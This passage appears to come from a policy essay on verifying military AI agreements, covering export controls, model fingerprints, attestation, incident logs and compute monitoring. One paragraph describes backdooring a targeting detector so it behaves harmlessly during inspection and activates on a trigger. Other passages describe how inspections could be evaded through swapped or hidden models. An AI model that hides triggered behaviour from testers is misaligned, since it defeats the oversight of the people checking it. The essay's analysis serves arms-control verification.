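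The exclusion of decision-support software is harder to defend. An old vision model in Maven can miss a target or mislabel one, even though an analyst makes the final choice. IANS reports that the September cuts removed a rule requiring people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. Such reviews might have caught some labelling errors, but they probably would not have saved the school in Minab, because several groups of people reviewed that target and all relied on the same outdated record.

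### The American and Chinese statements

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

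Without an agreed text, nobody can tell what the United States and China promised. A person is "involved" whether she approves each target or only launches a drone that then selects its own. The meaning of "control" is just as unclear, because China's 2022 working paper gave no test for it. By contrast, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their written accounts. That promise was also much narrower, covering a decision that very few people can make.

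The November statements may still be useful if officials turn them into specific measures. For example, the two governments could tell each other what their drones do when they lose their communication links, which would make an accidental clash easier to interpret. Neither government has announced such a step.

### Export controls and published weights

Governments can also try to keep guidance technology out of other countries' weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among 35 countries, sets common rules for exporting missiles, long-range drones and their parts. The rules are strictest for missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Its list includes guidance sets and the accurate gyroscopes and accelerometers that measure a missile's movement. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar agreement among 42 countries, covers conventional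 arms and many civilian products with military uses. Each member applies the lists through its own laws.

These controls work best on equipment that few companies make. Officials can trace a high-grade gyroscope through its manufacturer, buyer and shipping record, and customs officers can inspect the shipment. Ordinary cameras and small computers are much harder to control. Most of the processors in CSIS's records of parts from Russian drones came from American companies, although the United States restricts exports of such parts to Russia. The restrictions did not keep these processors out of Russia, but they may have raised its costs and delayed deliveries.

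Published weights are even harder to control. A small vehicle detector with seven million weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 14 megabytes, about as much as a few photographs. Anyone can copy the file, and no government can recall the copies. The Wassenaar lists also exempt software in the public domain, and American export rules generally do not apply to software that has been made public.

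In January 2025 the Biden administration added some model weights to the US export control list. The rule covered only unpublished models that had taken more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, far more than it takes to train any drone's detector. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, days before companies had to comply.

Removing the exemption for published software would do little about models that are already public. Russia's V2U reportedly runs a 2020 version of YOLO, which a new law could not retrieve. Stricter rules would also burden the researchers, farmers and road authorities who use the same models, and might stop independent experts from examining the models for faults.

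Governments have more influence over what happens to a model after it is downloaded. They can regulate the employees and contracts of a company that fine-tunes a detector on military images or helps a foreign army connect it to a warhead. American arms export rules require a licence for much of this work, but they do not stop an army with its own engineers and battlefield footage from doing the work itself.

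### Checking a missile and checking a model

A treaty needs some way to detect cheating, and inspectors have solved similar problems with missiles. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet Union's SS-20 missile but not its longer-range SS-25, which had a matching first stage. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, inspectors told them apart with neutron detectors. The SS-20's three nuclear warheads gave off a different pattern of neutrons from the SS-25's single warhead, so inspectors could identify a missile without opening it or learning how its warheads worked.

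The method relied on a signal that the Soviet Union could not easily fake or turn off. A model's weights give off no such signal. A computer running a civilian traffic detector looks the same from outside as one running a tank detector and may use about the same amount of power. A technician can also replace the model a few minutes after the inspectors leave, which nobody could do with an SS-20's warheads.

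Inspectors cannot confirm compliance just by watching the model operate, either. Help Net Security compares the problem to malware that runs harmlessly while analysts are observing it. A state could put a backdoor in its own detector so that it failed to detect people during a demonstration but detected them once a crew presented the trigger. Inspectors would be as unlikely as any other tester to find the trigger by accident.

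Politics adds to the difficulty. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. In *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, Albertson (2026) argues that a successor should focus on inspections and shared information instead of numerical limits. That may be sound advice for nuclear weapons, but information about AI models is harder to check and easier to misuse. Türkiye has stated that nothing in the September elements should require states to share source code or training data.

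### Sealed fingerprints

A state could commit itself to a model without showing it to anyone. Its engineers would run the weights through a hash function, a program that turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing one weight produces a completely different number, and nobody can work backwards from the number to the weights. To prevent an opponent from guessing the file, the engineers add a secret random number s and deposit the fingerprint

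c = H(w, s),

where w is the weights and H is the hash function. Later, they could reveal w and s to an agreed laboratory, which would recalculate c and confirm that the file is the one the state declared.

The fingerprint proves that a file has not changed, but it does not show what the model does or whether the state has other models. To find a stored backup, inspectors would have to read all the memory in a weapon and look for files that are not on the declared list. They could do this for a random sample of weapons. If 500 of an army's 10,000 drones carry an undeclared model, inspectors who check 60 drones have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 500. If their search detects the hidden file only half the time, their chance of finding at least one falls to 78%. If the army has time to wipe the drones before the inspection, the inspectors will probably find nothing.

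The fingerprint exposes almost nothing, but a full memory search could reveal maps, routes, weights and encryption keys. A sealed reader that displays only fingerprints would protect these secrets if both sides trusted it. Frequent updates would also reveal information, because an army that retrained its detector every week would have to declare 52 fingerprints a year, and an opponent could learn from the dates how quickly it responds to new camouflage.

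### Attestation

Attestation is cryptographic evidence from a device about which software it is running. When a weapon's computer starts, a protected chip calculates a fingerprint of each program and model the computer loads. An inspector then sends a random number, and the chip signs that number and the fingerprints with a key that should never leave the chip. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot replay an answer recorded before somebody changed the model.

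This would detect a swapped model more quickly than a visit, since inspectors could repeat the check whenever the weapon was switched on. It could miss a backup model that has not yet been loaded, or one stored on a second computer or a removable memory card. Designers could have the chip check all storage at every start, but they would then have to rule out hidden storage by physical inspection.

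The method also depends on the chip keeping its key secret. The owner has the weapon in its own workshop and may be able to extract the key and use it to sign false answers. Russia would have little reason to trust a security chip designed by an American company, and the Pentagon would not put a Russian one in a missile. A jointly designed chip might solve this, but adding it to every cheap drone would be expensive.

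The answers to attestation requests would be valuable intelligence. If an enemy had found a weakness in version 3 of a detector by testing a captured drone, it could use the answers to learn how many other drones still ran version 3. Sending the answers only to a neutral body would reduce that risk, but no such body exists for military AI.

### Logs after an incident

Help Net Security lists logs among the things states could agree to share. After a strike on a civilian site, a good log could show which model was active, how it had labelled the target, and whether a backup had taken over. To make later edits detectable, each entry can include a hash of the previous one. If the army regularly deposits the latest hash with a neutral party, it cannot rewrite earlier entries unnoticed, though it could still have recorded false information in the first place.

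A log would show that a backup had run, but might contain no trace of one that had stayed idle. For one-way drones, the log might not show even a backup that had run, because impact destroys the drone's recorder. The drone's transmissions also stop when the link fails, which is often when the backup starts.

Logs also contain some of the most sensitive information an army has, including camera images, routes and the reasons for choosing targets. Governments are reluctant to release this information even at home. Nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. The December draft of the elements required states to have internal procedures for investigating incidents, but these would not give other governments access to the evidence. States would be more likely to accept an agreement to share only a few facts, such as the model's version and whether a person had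 selected the target.

### Computing power

Training the largest AI models takes buildings full of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Help Net Security suggests that states could monitor the computing power each country uses for military AI, much as inspectors track nuclear material. Such monitoring might help with the large language models in decision-support systems, if states could tell military training apart from commercial training in the same data centres.

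Monitoring the computing power used for training would not work for small detectors. Suppose developers train one on 120,000 images, with 300 passes through the set and 50 billion calculations per image on each pass. The total is 1.8 × 10¹⁸ calculations, about 55 million times less than the threshold in the abandoned American rule. A single graphics card doing 20 trillion calculations a second would finish in 25 hours. Fine-tuning an existing model can take far less computation, so monitors would have to watch practically every gaming computer.

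Monitoring could not find a stored backup of a model of any size, because the model is already trained and storing it takes no computing power. However, monitoring would reveal where a country's data centres are, how much capacity they have and perhaps when the country is preparing a new system.

### Limits on visible hardware

States could instead limit weapons that inspectors can see and count, such as launchers and large drones, or restrict where armies keep them. If two countries agreed to keep armed drones out of a border zone, an armed drone there would break the agreement whichever AI model it carried. Inspectors would not need to find hidden backup copies of a model, and the countries would have to reveal only the numbers and locations of their weapons, as nuclear powers have done under past treaties.

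Small size is the main obstacle to checking compliance with a limit. The Soviet SS-20 missile was more than 16 metres long and travelled on a special vehicle, while a Ukrainian guidance module is smaller than a bar of soap. Russia and Ukraine build drones by the million, many from civilian parts in ordinary workshops. A limit would be more practical for ships, large uncrewed aircraft and missile launchers, which satellites can often see. A limit would also treat a carefully tested weapon the same as a badly outdated one.

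Some physical features can show whether an operator could have controlled a weapon. The V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in late 2025 had no communication link, according to CSIS, so no operator could have supervised them or called them back. A treaty could require every armed drone to carry a working receiver, and investigators could check the wreckage for one. But a receiver would not prove that anyone was supervising the drone when it attacked.
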